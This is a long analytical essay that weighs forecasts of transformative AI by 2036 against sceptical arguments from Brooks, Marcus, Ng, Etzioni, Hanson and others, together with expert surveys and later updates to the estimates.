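The private evidence is a more serious problem for anyone else who wanted to rely on the forecast. Karnofsky did not publish the list of open problems with his post, and he did not expect outside readers to share his view of it. To do so, they would have to become experts or find advisers they trusted as much as he trusted his. The forecast could therefore be reasonable for him but less so for his readers. What he published makes a good case that nobody could rule out transformative AI by 2036, but a much weaker case that the probability was 10% rather than, say, 3%.

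He also conceded that no estimate had a solid basis, but said he could find no solid justification for a figure below 10%. A sceptic could say the same about a figure above 2%. The main reason to choose 10% in particular is his advisers' personal estimates, so doubts about them weaken the case for that figure.

The vagueness of "transformative AI" made the forecast somewhat easier to accept, because AI needed to meet only one of his three conditions. A forecaster who doubted that machines would ever do most jobs might still expect them to transform research or surveillance. The vagueness also means that two people who both say "10%" may have quite different events in mind.

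### The reply to Pascal's Mugging

Pascal's Mugging is a thought experiment in which a stranger asks for a person's wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. The promise is almost certainly false, but if the reward is large enough, multiplying it by even a tiny probability seems to justify handing over the wallet. Critics of work on AI risk sometimes claim that it relies on the same reasoning, with a huge disaster in place of the huge reward.

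Karnofsky had made this criticism himself, but answered that his 10% came from an investigation that could have turned out differently. He would have given a much lower figure if the list of open problems had been longer and more varied, or if his advisers had given lower odds. He did not expect to find a good reason to go below 10% without another six to twelve months of work.

He added that he could tell a 10% chance from a smaller one. For example, he put at most a 5% chance on meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within twenty years, and the same on a highly effective drug against a broad range of cancers. He wrote that before his investigation, these might have seemed about as likely as transformative AI.

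The reply answers the charge as it is usually stated. People insure against one-in-ten risks, and his conclusion would be worth acting on even without astronomical stakes. The comparisons show that he was not giving 10% to every exciting technology, but they can't show that the events he gives 10% happen about 10% of the time.

### No fire alarm

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which by 2017 worked on the dangers of advanced AI. In October of that year he published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an argument about when to start preparing. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reacted 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10% of the time. Five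 of eight groups of three students never reported the smoke.

Yudkowsky attributed people's inaction more to fear of looking foolish than to doubt that there was a fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but it lets people leave without embarrassment because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He predicted that AI would produce plenty of warning signs but never an alarm of this kind, so people who planned to start work on safety once AGI was clearly near would wait until it was too late.

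He supported the prediction partly with examples from history. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one. If the people closest to the work could be so wrong, outsiders were even less likely to foresee a breakthrough, because its date depends on what the best-informed team knows.

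Yudkowsky also thought experts judged the difficulty of AGI by their current tools. He estimated that one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier. At one conference, most of a panel of well-known researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. They named a robot that puts away clean dishes without breaking them, and a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences where it takes common sense to tell what a pronoun refers to. Programs were then scoring 50% to 60%, and within months a new result reached about 70%. Yudkowsky took the panel's hesitation as a sign that their confident long-range statements did not come from any worked-out model of progress.

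This is a good argument against being sure that AGI is far away, but it also makes fast progress weaker evidence that AGI will come early. If a run of records like ImageNet's is about as likely fifty years before AGI as ten years before, seeing one should hardly change anyone's estimate of when AGI will arrive. Yudkowsky came close to accepting this, since he expected people to stay about as uncertain as they were in 2017 until shortly before AGI arrived. In that case, most of his argument would have applied just as well in 1975, and other evidence is needed to show that early AGI was probable enough to make preparation worthwhile.

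He did find some progress informative, though. He thought Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had mostly shown that chess was easier than people believed. AlphaGo shifted his view more because its methods looked general. He agreed with Karnofsky that the kind of progress AI made was more informative than its speed.

His historical examples are also one-sided. Flight and nuclear power both arrived, and he named no technology that experts called fifty years away and that did not arrive soon. One commenter under the essay, who worked on applications of AI, argued that a lack of visible signs is still weak evidence that AGI is not close. The commenter found new papers disappointing about as often as impressive, which would be surprising if secret research were far ahead.

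The claim that people need an alarm before they act is also doubtful. Grace (2021), in *Beyond fire alarms*, pointed out that climate change, ozone depletion and genetic engineering all prompted a great deal of caution without any single moment when worry became acceptable. Evidence and social permission to worry can build up gradually. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni went further and expected recognisable warning signs, which he called canaries, to appear in time. As the reply *New article from Oren Etzioni* noted, such signs help only if they appear long enough before AGI.

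### The same date in later estimates

Several later forecasts also gave a probability for 2036, which makes it possible to follow the estimate over time.

| Forecast | Made in | Level of AI | Chance by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 2016 | Transformative AI | At least 10% |
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | 15% |
| Davidson | 2021 | AGI | 8% (range 1–18%) |
| Karnofsky | 2021 | Transformative AI | More than 10% |
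| Cotra | 2022 | Transformative AI, with a lower bar | 35% |

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used "biological anchors" to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. She estimated how much it would cost to train a network as large as a human brain to do the hardest tasks people do, and when somebody could afford it. She defined transformative AI as software that could speed up world economic growth tenfold, to 20–30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. Her median date was 2050.

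In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky drew on her report, Davidson's and others to give transformative AI more than a 10% chance by 2036 and about a 50% chance by 2060. His minimum for 2036 was the same as in 2016, although five of the twenty years had passed. Someone who gave exactly 10% in 2016, spread evenly over the twenty years, would have had about 8% left for the last fifteen, so keeping the figure above 10% amounts to a small increase. Elsewhere he wrote that steady economic growth made him especially sceptical of dates as early as 2036.

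*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, an outside review, judged the 2021 figures reasonable given the reports behind them. But many of those reports came from Open Philanthropy itself, so the 2021 figures don't independently confirm the earlier ones.

The largest change came when Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, raised her estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She cited surprisingly fast progress, but also the possibility of training AI on shorter tasks and a lower bar for what counts as transformative. Because the lower bar is a change of definition, only part of the rise reflects AI progress since 2020.

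Some people had expected AGI much sooner all along. In a discussion of Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), a participant described a 2017 exercise in which eight researchers from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks, each drew a curve of their beliefs about when AGI would arrive. Six reached 50% by 2035, and the median answer was 2034. The institute attracted people worried about such risks, but their answers show that some forecasts at the time were much bolder than Karnofsky's 10%.

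Yudkowsky complained in that post that figures like "10% by 2036" had been too weak and had done damage. He compared giving them to an expert on a sinking steamship calmly announcing a 10% chance that it will take on enough water to sink as early as next week. In the replies on another forum, one commenter answered that most of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety had targeted earlier dates and higher risks. Another called Karnofsky's 2016 discussion of general methods "pretty prescient". Yudkowsky did not say what evidence from 2016 should have led Karnofsky to a higher number, so his complaint doesn't show that 10% was unreasonable at the time.

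By 2025 and 2026, forecasters were mostly arguing about earlier dates and different milestones. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judged that Cotra's 2020 assumptions had held up well but that a date in the 2050s "no longer seems plausible". Early in 2026, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her January forecasts about software engineering already looked much too conservative.

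AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with an automated coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the chance that AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028 at just under 30%, about twice its author's earlier estimate. Neither milestone amounts to transformative AI, which must change the wider world or be able to. But someone who gives fully automated AI research about a 30% chance by the end of 2028 would presumably put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 well above the 10% that Karnofsky defended in 2016.

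## The case that the progress was narrow and the danger distant

The best-known sceptics of the 2010s accepted the results in image recognition, speech recognition and Go, and some had built such systems themselves. They objected, for different reasons, to the conclusions other people drew from those results.

### Performance and competence

In 2017 MIT Technology Review published *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* by Rodney Brooks, a founder of robot companies who once ran MIT's main AI laboratory. The essay responds to a news story's claim that robots would take half of all jobs within 10 to 20 years. According to the story, the number of American grounds and maintenance workers would fall from one million to 50,000. Brooks pointed out that no robots were doing this work and that nobody had given a realistic demonstration of one that could.

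Brooks blamed such forecasts partly on people's habit of inferring broad competence from performance on one task, which works well for judging other people but misleads them about machines. Someone who says that a photo shows people playing Frisbee in a park can also say roughly how far a Frisbee flies, whether it is edible and whether a three-month-old could play. The programs that labelled photos in 2017 could answer none of these questions. Words like "learn" encourage the mistake because they cover very different abilities. Readers who hear that a machine has learned something imagine human learning, which transfers easily to new subjects. Brooks wrote that machine learning required researchers to prepare special code, special data and a custom design for each new problem.

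This last claim bears on Karnofsky's argument, which relied on one family of methods working across many tasks. The evidence was mixed, because a fairly general method produced narrow programs. DeepMind's Atari program needed less tailoring than Brooks described because it used the same design for every game, but it had to learn each game from scratch. Narrow programs could still put many drivers and clerks out of work if companies could build one cheaply for each job. Brooks's warning is stronger for machines that do science or escape their makers' control, since these would need much broader competence.

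Brooks also doubted that the pace would last. His example was the iPod, whose storage for up to $400 rose from 10 to 160 gigabytes between 2002 and 2007. At that rate a 2017 model would have held about 160,000 gigabytes, but the best iPhone of 2017 held 256. Growth stopped once a device could hold all the music and video a reasonable person wanted. Brooks thought deep learning was an isolated event, thirty years in the making, and that no law governed how often such events would happen. That is a good reason not to extend the ImageNet curve, but it does not show that the next breakthrough was more than twenty years away. Demand for machines that can do more of people's work is also less likely to level off than demand for storage.

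Even a working invention may spread slowly. Brooks noted that new factories still used a type of controller introduced in 1968, and that many cars sold in 2017 would probably still be on the road in 2040. A similar lag between an AI system's first success in tests and its wide use could delay the harm beyond the twenty-year window. Brooks made an exception for software, which costs almost nothing to release. That exception is important because a program that writes or talks can run on computers people already own.

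Brooks believed that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run, and that they were probably doing both with AI. His example in a 2025 post shows that the long run can last decades. In 1949 Edmund Berkeley expected machines to work as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists, and 75 years later Brooks counted the first two as achieved. Brooks also expected any dangerous machine to arrive after a long series of less capable ones, which would give people time to adapt. Yudkowsky answered, as described earlier, that people can see plenty of warning signs and still not act.

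### Marcus's ten limits

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, made a more technical version of the case. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, listed ten limits of the method, most of them with examples:

- Deep learning needs a great many examples. A person who hears that a "schmister" is a sister over 10 and under 21 knows at once whether they have one. Networks could not learn from a definition like this.
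- Skills transfer badly, because networks often rely on surface patterns. A popular video claimed that DeepMind's program had realised that the best way to win *Breakout*, a game about knocking down a wall with a ball, was to dig a tunnel. When researchers at the company Vicarious changed the height of the player's paddle, a newer DeepMind program failed. Language programs had the same trouble. Robin Jia and Percy Liang added distracting sentences to the passages in a reading test, and the average accuracy of 16 models fell from 75% to 36%.
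- They struggle to recombine familiar parts. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found that language networks coped with small changes but failed "spectacularly" when a new command required them to put known pieces together systematically.
- They have trouble with what a text leaves unsaid. To work out who is leaving, a reader must notice the difference between "John promised Mary to leave" and "John promised to leave Mary".
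- They learn correlations without causes. Taller children know more words, but growing taller does not teach them any.
- They are easy to fool. One network mistook a 3D-printed turtle for a rifle.

He also argued that networks are opaque, make little use of existing knowledge, work best in a world that stays the same, and are hard to build into reliable products.

Marcus traced many of these limits to a single weakness, neural networks' difficulty with inputs far from their training data. He had demonstrated it in 1997 by training small networks to repeat binary numbers, using only even numbers, which all end in 0. The networks learned to repeat even numbers, including some they had not seen, but failed on every odd number. Given 15 (1111 in binary), a network answered 14 (1110). In training, the last digit of the right answer had always been 0, so nothing had taught the network to copy that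 digit. A person would have guessed the general rule. Adding nodes or layers did not help, and Marcus argued that the deep networks of 2018 still worked well near their training data and broke down further away.

This was strong evidence against the idea that training larger networks of the same type would be enough to reach general intelligence. It was much weaker evidence about how long reaching it would take. Nine of Marcus's ten headings include the words "thus far", and he didn't estimate how long the limits would last. He wanted researchers to keep deep learning and combine it with symbolic AI, in which programs apply explicit rules to symbols, as in algebra. Karnofsky had also assumed that deep learning might need one to three further breakthroughs. They differed mainly in emphasis, since Marcus described what was missing while Karnofsky asked whether anything clearly prevented researchers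 from supplying it within twenty years.

### What happened to the limits

Later systems at least partly overcame some of these limits. In 2020 OpenAI gave GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, definitions of invented words, and it generally used them sensibly in new sentences, a task quite close to the schmister test. In 2023 Lake and Baroni reported that a standard type of network could match people at recombining familiar parts after training on a long series of tasks designed to practise that skill. The network still failed at kinds of recombination it had not practised, so the result removes one of Marcus's examples but supports his general diagnosis.

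Marcus maintained in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, that the central weakness remains and that large language models (LLMs), the descendants of systems like GPT-2, still tend to break down on problems unlike those in their training data. But he admitted in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* that, in his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he had not anticipated how well a system like Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches the web and writes reports, might work. He thought the essay was right in most other respects.

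In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (2026), Marcus argued that Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, was that advance and that it vindicated him. The tool's leaked source code included a 3,167-line component full of hand-written if-then rules, which he took as proof that Anthropic had adopted the combination of neural networks and symbolic AI he had recommended for 25 years.

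The leaked code shows that the tool is a hybrid, but not how much of its ability comes from the rules. Finding out would require running the same rules with an older language model, or the new model with simpler rules, and Marcus reported no such comparison. Even if he is right about the cause, his explanation weakens the case that advanced AI was distant, because it would mean that engineers supplied a missing ingredient within about eight years of his critique, using techniques that already existed.

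Marcus still denies that AI is generally intelligent. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, an essay from early 2026, Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Marcus acknowledged that LLMs do well on benchmarks, write fluently about many fields and have correctly solved some open mathematical problems. But they argued that AGI also requires reliable performance in unfamiliar situations, and they saw no evidence that any system had achieved this. Someone can accept this and still expect large problems, because neither mass unemployment nor automated fraud requires AGI as they define it.

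### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng taught AI at Stanford and built it at Google before becoming chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company. In *The case against killer robots*, a 2015 interview on the news site Splinter, he said he saw no "realistic path" from the systems he worked on to the dangers that Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking described. He compared worrying about evil superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and in his own written version he added that nobody had landed on the planet yet.

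Ng's comparison to overpopulation on Mars combines two claims: that the problem is very far away, and that nobody can do anything useful about it now. A problem can be distant without being hopeless to work on. Before Mars could become overpopulated, people would have to reach it, settle there and multiply for generations, and nobody knows what those settlers would need. But by 2015, researchers had small learning systems that pursued a numerical reward, and could use them to study how a reward goes wrong. In an online discussion called *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"), one participant objected that Ng had assumed what he needed to show by picking a problem that it would be absurd to work on. By that participant's account, LeCun held the milder view that human-level AI was not near but would raise important issues when it arrived, and that people should discuss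 those issues but not yet act on them.

Ng's reasons also relied partly on consciousness. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that he saw no clear path to sentient machines and that they might take hundreds or thousands of years. But a machine without feelings could do the kind of harm Karnofsky described if it had a badly specified goal and enough ability to pursue it.

Etzioni, who headed the Allen Institute for AI, had a better version of this objection. Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes him as saying that the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". A program can be very good at answering questions and still act only when asked, so greater intelligence does not automatically bring danger. This argument is less reassuring if people choose to build machines that act for themselves, and the Atari programs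 were already simple examples of such machines.

Ng expected AI to cause a lot of trouble, though people often quote his Mars remark as if he expected nothing serious. His worst case in InformationWeek's *Artificial Intelligence Will Put Us Out Of Work* (2015) was widespread unemployment, which could easily count as a large problem, and he warned about jobs again in 2016 and 2017. He and Marcus were two of the decade's most prominent sceptics, but they disagreed about how capable AI already was, and Ng was the more optimistic. In 2016 he wrote that AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second of thought. Marcus replied that people understand a sentence in that time and machines could not.

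In September 2016 the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a project based at Stanford, published its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*. Its panel of 17 experts found no reason to consider AI an imminent threat to humanity and did not expect machines with long-term goals of their own in the near future, though it did expect AI to disrupt some kinds of work. The panel's considered judgement deserves some weight, but it covers a shorter period than the forecasts it seems to contradict. A person could agree that no threat was imminent and still think transformative AI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036.

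### Etzioni's poll

The same month, Etzioni published the results of a poll intended to show that experts did not share the fears in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the details. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous question to 193 of its Fellows, whom it elects for sustained contributions to the field. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty Fellows answered:

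| Answer | Share | Number of Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, objected that he had not asked the experts about threats. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had himself answered "more than 25 years" and was very worried. He and Dafoe also pointed out that most people do not ignore climate change even though its worst effects are decades away. In their view, Etzioni could equally have reported that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

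Dafoe and Russell cited an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom as evidence about threats. Among the most-cited AI researchers who replied, more than half gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly or extremely badly for humanity. This is better evidence because the survey asked directly about harm, but only 29 of the 100 most-cited researchers took part. Etzioni replied that the two sides agreed on the need for data.

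Another weakness of the poll, which matters more for a twenty-year forecast, is that each Fellow could choose only one period. Someone who saw a 20% chance within 25 years and an 80% chance later would naturally choose "more than 25 years". Suppose the 54 Fellows who gave that answer all saw a 20% chance within 25 years, the six who chose 10–25 years saw a 60% chance, and the twenty who said "never" saw none. The average would be 18%. If the 54 saw only a 2% chance, the average would be about 6%. Both averages are consistent with the poll results, but they fall on opposite sides of Karnofsky's 10%. Superintelligence is also a much higher bar than transformative AI, let alone AI that causes a national crisis.

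Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, suspected that Müller and Bostrom's survey produced early dates because many of their respondents worked on AGI. Early in 2017 he surveyed 200 authors from two leading AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and several hundred readers of a news site. He asked when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI exists, defining it as a computer that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The table gives the median answers.

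| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| News-site readers | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

Walsh emphasised that the experts expected HLMI decades later than the public did, and thought society might have more time to prepare than people feared. His figures support this, but they also show that typical AI experts gave a 10% chance of machines that could do most jobs within 18 years, which is very close to Karnofsky's estimate for transformative AI. The experts may not have thought hard about such dates, a doubt Karnofsky had about all these surveys. Still, mainstream researchers who considered advanced AI distant generally thought it possible by the mid-2030s. The economist Robin Hanson was more sceptical because of past rates of progress.

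### Harms already present

Another group of critics thought the public debate should have been about the AI that companies and governments were already using, because its flaws were hurting people. The best-known evidence came from *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial programs that guess from a photo whether a person is male or female.

Lighter-skinned people made up 80% of one standard set of test photos and 86% of another, so a program could do badly on darker-skinned people and still get a high average score. To measure the difference, Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and because typical skin colour differs greatly between the three African countries and the three Nordic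 ones. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point medical scale, and the researchers divided the portraits into four groups by sex and by lighter or darker skin.

All three programs did worst on darker-skinned women. The highest error rate for this group was 34.7% (roughly 94 of about 270 women), while no program got more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men wrong (about three of 385). The pictures were official portraits with steady light and a fixed pose, so difficult photographs can't explain the gap. The worst program's error rate on darker-skinned women was not very far below the 50% expected from guessing.

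"Gender Shades" tested how accurately software classified people's sex from photos, not how accurately it identified them, and it did not measure harm directly. Buolamwini and Gebru linked its findings to possible harm through police use of face recognition. At least 117 million Americans were in face-recognition networks used by law enforcement, and earlier research had found that some such systems misidentified women, young people and people of colour more often. A confident but wrong match could lead to a false accusation.

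Their paper supports a position that differs from both Karnofsky's and Ng's, though it is not about long-term forecasts. On this view, AI causes problems for society, and the argument from rapid progress isn't needed to show it. The harm comes from people with power over others using unreliable programs, so it would continue if research stopped. Faster progress might reduce the harm by making the programs more accurate, but more accurate programs would also be more effective for surveillance. The remedy is to test systems on the full range of people they affect and to regulate their use, which can begin without predicting AGI.

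This is a persuasive case for acting on present harms, but it is not evidence that future ones are unlikely. The two concerns can compete for limited research funds and public attention, yet better rules for testing AI before its release would help with both. The pace of progress also has some bearing on present harms, since deep learning's rapid gains were a large part of why face analysis became good enough to sell. *Gender Shades* alone does not establish a large problem in the sense used here. That would require evidence that such errors, across policing, hiring and lending, added up to damage on the scale of a national crisis.

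### A sceptic who changed his mind

The journalist Dylan Matthews had a different objection, which was that speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting effective altruism from the great good it could do for the poorest people. He had come to the movement through its work on global poverty, and he gave this warning in Vox after a 2015 conference where, to his surprise, most people wanted to talk about AI. In 2026 he wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he named two habits of thought that had misled him.

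He had taken the silence of established institutions as evidence that the danger was not serious. Otherwise, he reasoned, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He now thinks these institutions are worse at prediction than he assumed, or have less reason to try. He had also distrusted any argument that required several leaps of imagination. Self-driving cars seemed real to him because companies were already testing them, but a machine that could outsmart people did not seem real. He still finds such speculation unreliable in general, but thinks it worked "shockingly well" in this case.

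Matthews's new position is more moderate than the title of his essay suggests. He thinks he should have been open to the possibility that AI would matter enormously, and he now takes bold forecasts from the same community seriously. But he does not consider economic growth of 30% a year the most likely outcome, and he doubts that AI will direct robot factories in the desert any time soon. He also works for Coefficient Giving, which made the 10% forecast under its old name, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

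He changed his mind because AI had become so capable and important, and because some of the people he met in 2015 had gained so much influence over it. Neither development means that AI has caused a large problem for society. His change of mind also does not refute Brooks or Marcus, who based their doubts on how the programs worked, not on insurers' silence. His original complaint was about priorities, but he does not compare what the money and talent achieved in AI with what they could have done against poverty.

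## The argument from past rates of progress and earlier booms

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, thought that human-level AI was probably centuries away. He compared how far the field had come in twenty years with how far it still had to go, whereas Brooks and Marcus argued from what the programs of their day could not do. He also argued that excitement about automation comes in waves, and that each earlier wave had ended in disappointment.

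### Twenty years divided by the share covered

Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, a blog post from August 2012, looked back over two decades after attending a conference of researchers who apply probability to AI. He guessed that in the areas he knew best, the field had covered 5–10% of the distance between its abilities twenty years earlier and human-level ability. This share is called fractional progress. He had noticed no acceleration. If progress continues in a straight line, then

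total time = 20 years ÷ share of the distance covered.

If the past 20 years covered 10% of the distance to human-level AI, the whole distance would take 200 years at the same rate, with 180 remaining. If they covered 5%, it would take 400 years, with 380 remaining. Small differences between low answers change the total greatly, since 1% gives 2,000 years and 20% gives 100. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates, and perhaps many centuries.

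Over the next five years he asked the same question of other experts he happened to meet at conferences, at private events or after talks. About 15 people answered. Melanie Mitchell estimated 5% for analogical reasoning, Claire Cardie 20% for language processing, and Aaron Dollar less than 1% for robotic grasping. Two people said that programs for constraint satisfaction, which search for a solution that meets a list of conditions, had passed human level twenty years earlier. One respondent studied human vision, not machine vision. The sample is too small and haphazard to establish how experienced researchers would typically answer, though it can suggest it.

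In the table in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*, the three entries that report steady progress all date from 2012. The four that report acceleration date from 2014 to 2016, and three of those people had noticed it only in the previous few years. Two others, in 2014 and 2015, thought progress in their fields was slowing down. The sample is very small, but the timing fits the spread of deep learning, so Hanson may have measured the rate of progress in a period that was just ending.

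### The same question, with an answer ten times shorter

In 2016 a larger survey asked machine learning researchers nearly the same thing. Each named a subfield and estimated what fraction of the distance to human-level ability it had covered since they started working in it. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates both sets of answers, using 107 responses from the 2016 survey, and counts the years remaining from 2020. (HLAI stands for human-level AI.)

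| Whose answers | Median years from 2020 | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's respondents, 2012–2017 | 372 | 2392 |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 36 | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, on deep learning or machine learning as a whole | 32 | 2052 |
| 2016 survey, on narrower subfields | 44 | 2064 |
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the subfield | 24 | 2044 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the subfield | 86 | 2106 |
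| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield | 142 | 2162 |

A single answer of 5%, given in 2012, would produce the figure of 372 years, which is 400 years minus the 20 already past and the 8 between 2012 and 2020.

Experience explains much of the gap. Hanson asked only people with twenty years in their field, and when AI Impacts restricted the 2016 survey in the same way, the median rose from 36 years to 142, though only eight people remained. Veterans may have a better sense of how hard the problems are, as Hanson believes. But veterans and newcomers can also give different dates while agreeing about everything that has happened. Suppose that between 1996 and 2011 a subfield covered 6.25% of the distance, and that by 2016 it had reached 25%. Someone who started in 1996 would report 25% progress in twenty years, which implies 60 more years. Someone who started in 2011 would have seen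 the subfield cover a fifth of the remaining distance in five years, which implies only 20 more. The estimates differ because only the veteran's average includes the slow years. Which estimate is the better guide depends on whether the recent speed will last, and neither answer provides evidence about that.

The two surveys also covered different subjects. Hanson's included analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody in the 2016 survey named. Machine learning researchers may have overlooked abilities outside their own field that human-level AI needs. Answers about machine learning as a whole also implied that it would reach human level 12 years earlier than answers about its subfields did. The whole presumably could not reach human level before its subfields, so this discrepancy suggests that people had not thought very carefully about their answers.

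Two-thirds of the 2016 respondents said that progress was accelerating, compared with 44% of those who answered this question for Hanson. A straight-line extrapolation assumes no acceleration. It also requires a rule for combining subfields, and AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. If a few methods serve most subfields, as Karnofsky thought possible, many subfields could reach that level together. The median date would be too early, though, if one essential ability lagged far behind.

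### What a straight line assumes about computing power

The main objection to Hanson's figure is that the years he averaged over were not years of constant effort. Money, researchers and above all computing power were growing throughout. Suppose the computing power available to AI researchers grew a thousandfold in the twenty years before 2012, which is roughly right. Continuing at the same rate for another 372 years would multiply it by

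1,000^(372 ÷ 20) ≈ 10^56.

All the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth could not power that much computation on conventional machines. Evolution produced human intelligence with far less. So either computing power stops growing long before then, and the past twenty years are a poor guide to the next few hundred, or human-level AI needs much less computation than a straight-line extrapolation implies.

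Experts' percentages may not grow in a straight line. An account that starts with £1,000 and earns 10% a year takes about 48 years to reach £100,000, a tenth of the way to £1 million. A saver who extrapolated from there in a straight line would expect to wait 480 years in total, but the account reaches £1 million after about 73. If researchers judge progress by visible ability, and ability improves mostly in the last few multiplications of computing power, their estimates will stay low until quite late.

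Hanson partly answers this in *This Time Isn't Different*. He accepts that machines improve exponentially, but suggests that the ability needed to replace people varies between jobs by many powers of ten. If jobs are spread evenly across those powers of ten, each tenfold improvement displaces about the same number of workers, so exponential progress has slow and steady effects. This fits the history of automation well enough. But it makes his forecast depend on how fast computing power grows, and spending on AI rose much faster in the 2010s than in the two decades he had averaged over. If the number of tenfold increases per decade tripled, his 380 years would shrink to about 127. His answer also doesn't change the impossible total of computing power.

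The objection does not make the short estimates reliable either. The 32- and 36-year figures come largely from researchers who had seen only years of fast-growing budgets, and spending cannot multiply every year for three decades. Computing power may also not be the main constraint, since more chips will not be enough if nobody knows how to build a general intelligence.

### Smooth progress and sudden progress

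Even if advanced AI would take two centuries on average, the chance of it arriving within twenty years depends on how it is developed. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), recorded that September, Hanson still expected human-level AI to take at least a century, and he explained why his estimate did not translate into a constant yearly chance. If AI could arrive through a single unpredictable discovery, an average wait of 200 years would mean a chance of 1 in 200 each year, or about 9.5% over twenty years, which is close to Karnofsky's 10%. If AI instead arrives through thousands of small improvements, the total time will be close to the average, and the chance of finishing in the first twenty years is practically zero.

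Hanson believed the second picture. He pointed out that in every academic field the most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and that the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. He agreed that AlphaGo was a jump, but thought it no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing. Citations are a weak measure here because they count how much attention a paper gets, not how much it adds to what machines can do. AlexNet combined old methods, new data and faster chips, which supports Hanson's view of how inventions happen, yet it changed computer vision within a few years.

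Hanson also defended asking experts about past progress instead of for a date. Researchers who put human-level AI 40 or 50 years away gave much later dates when asked when most people would lose their jobs. Hanson took this inconsistency as a sign that their dates were not well considered. His own question has a similar weakness, though, because experts can remember how far the field has come but have to guess the total distance to human-level AI.

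### Letter puzzles and other old answers

At 5% per twenty years, analogical reasoning should have advanced another 3.5 percentage points by late 2026, 14 years after the first answers. Hanson had asked people to judge each field as researchers conceived it twenty years earlier, so that nobody could redefine a field around its later successes. This makes it possible to check the estimate for analogical reasoning, because Mitchell's best-known work in the early 1990s was Copycat, a program that solved puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what should ijk change to?"

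Language models learned to solve many of these puzzles without being specially designed for them. In one informal trial in the early 2020s, an OpenAI model gave the expected answer to nine of ten. Its one miss was on the puzzle "if 'a' becomes 'ab', what does 'z' become?" It answered "zb", but the puzzle-setter presumably wanted "zy", going backwards from the end of the alphabet. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on a range of analogy problems, including letter puzzles.

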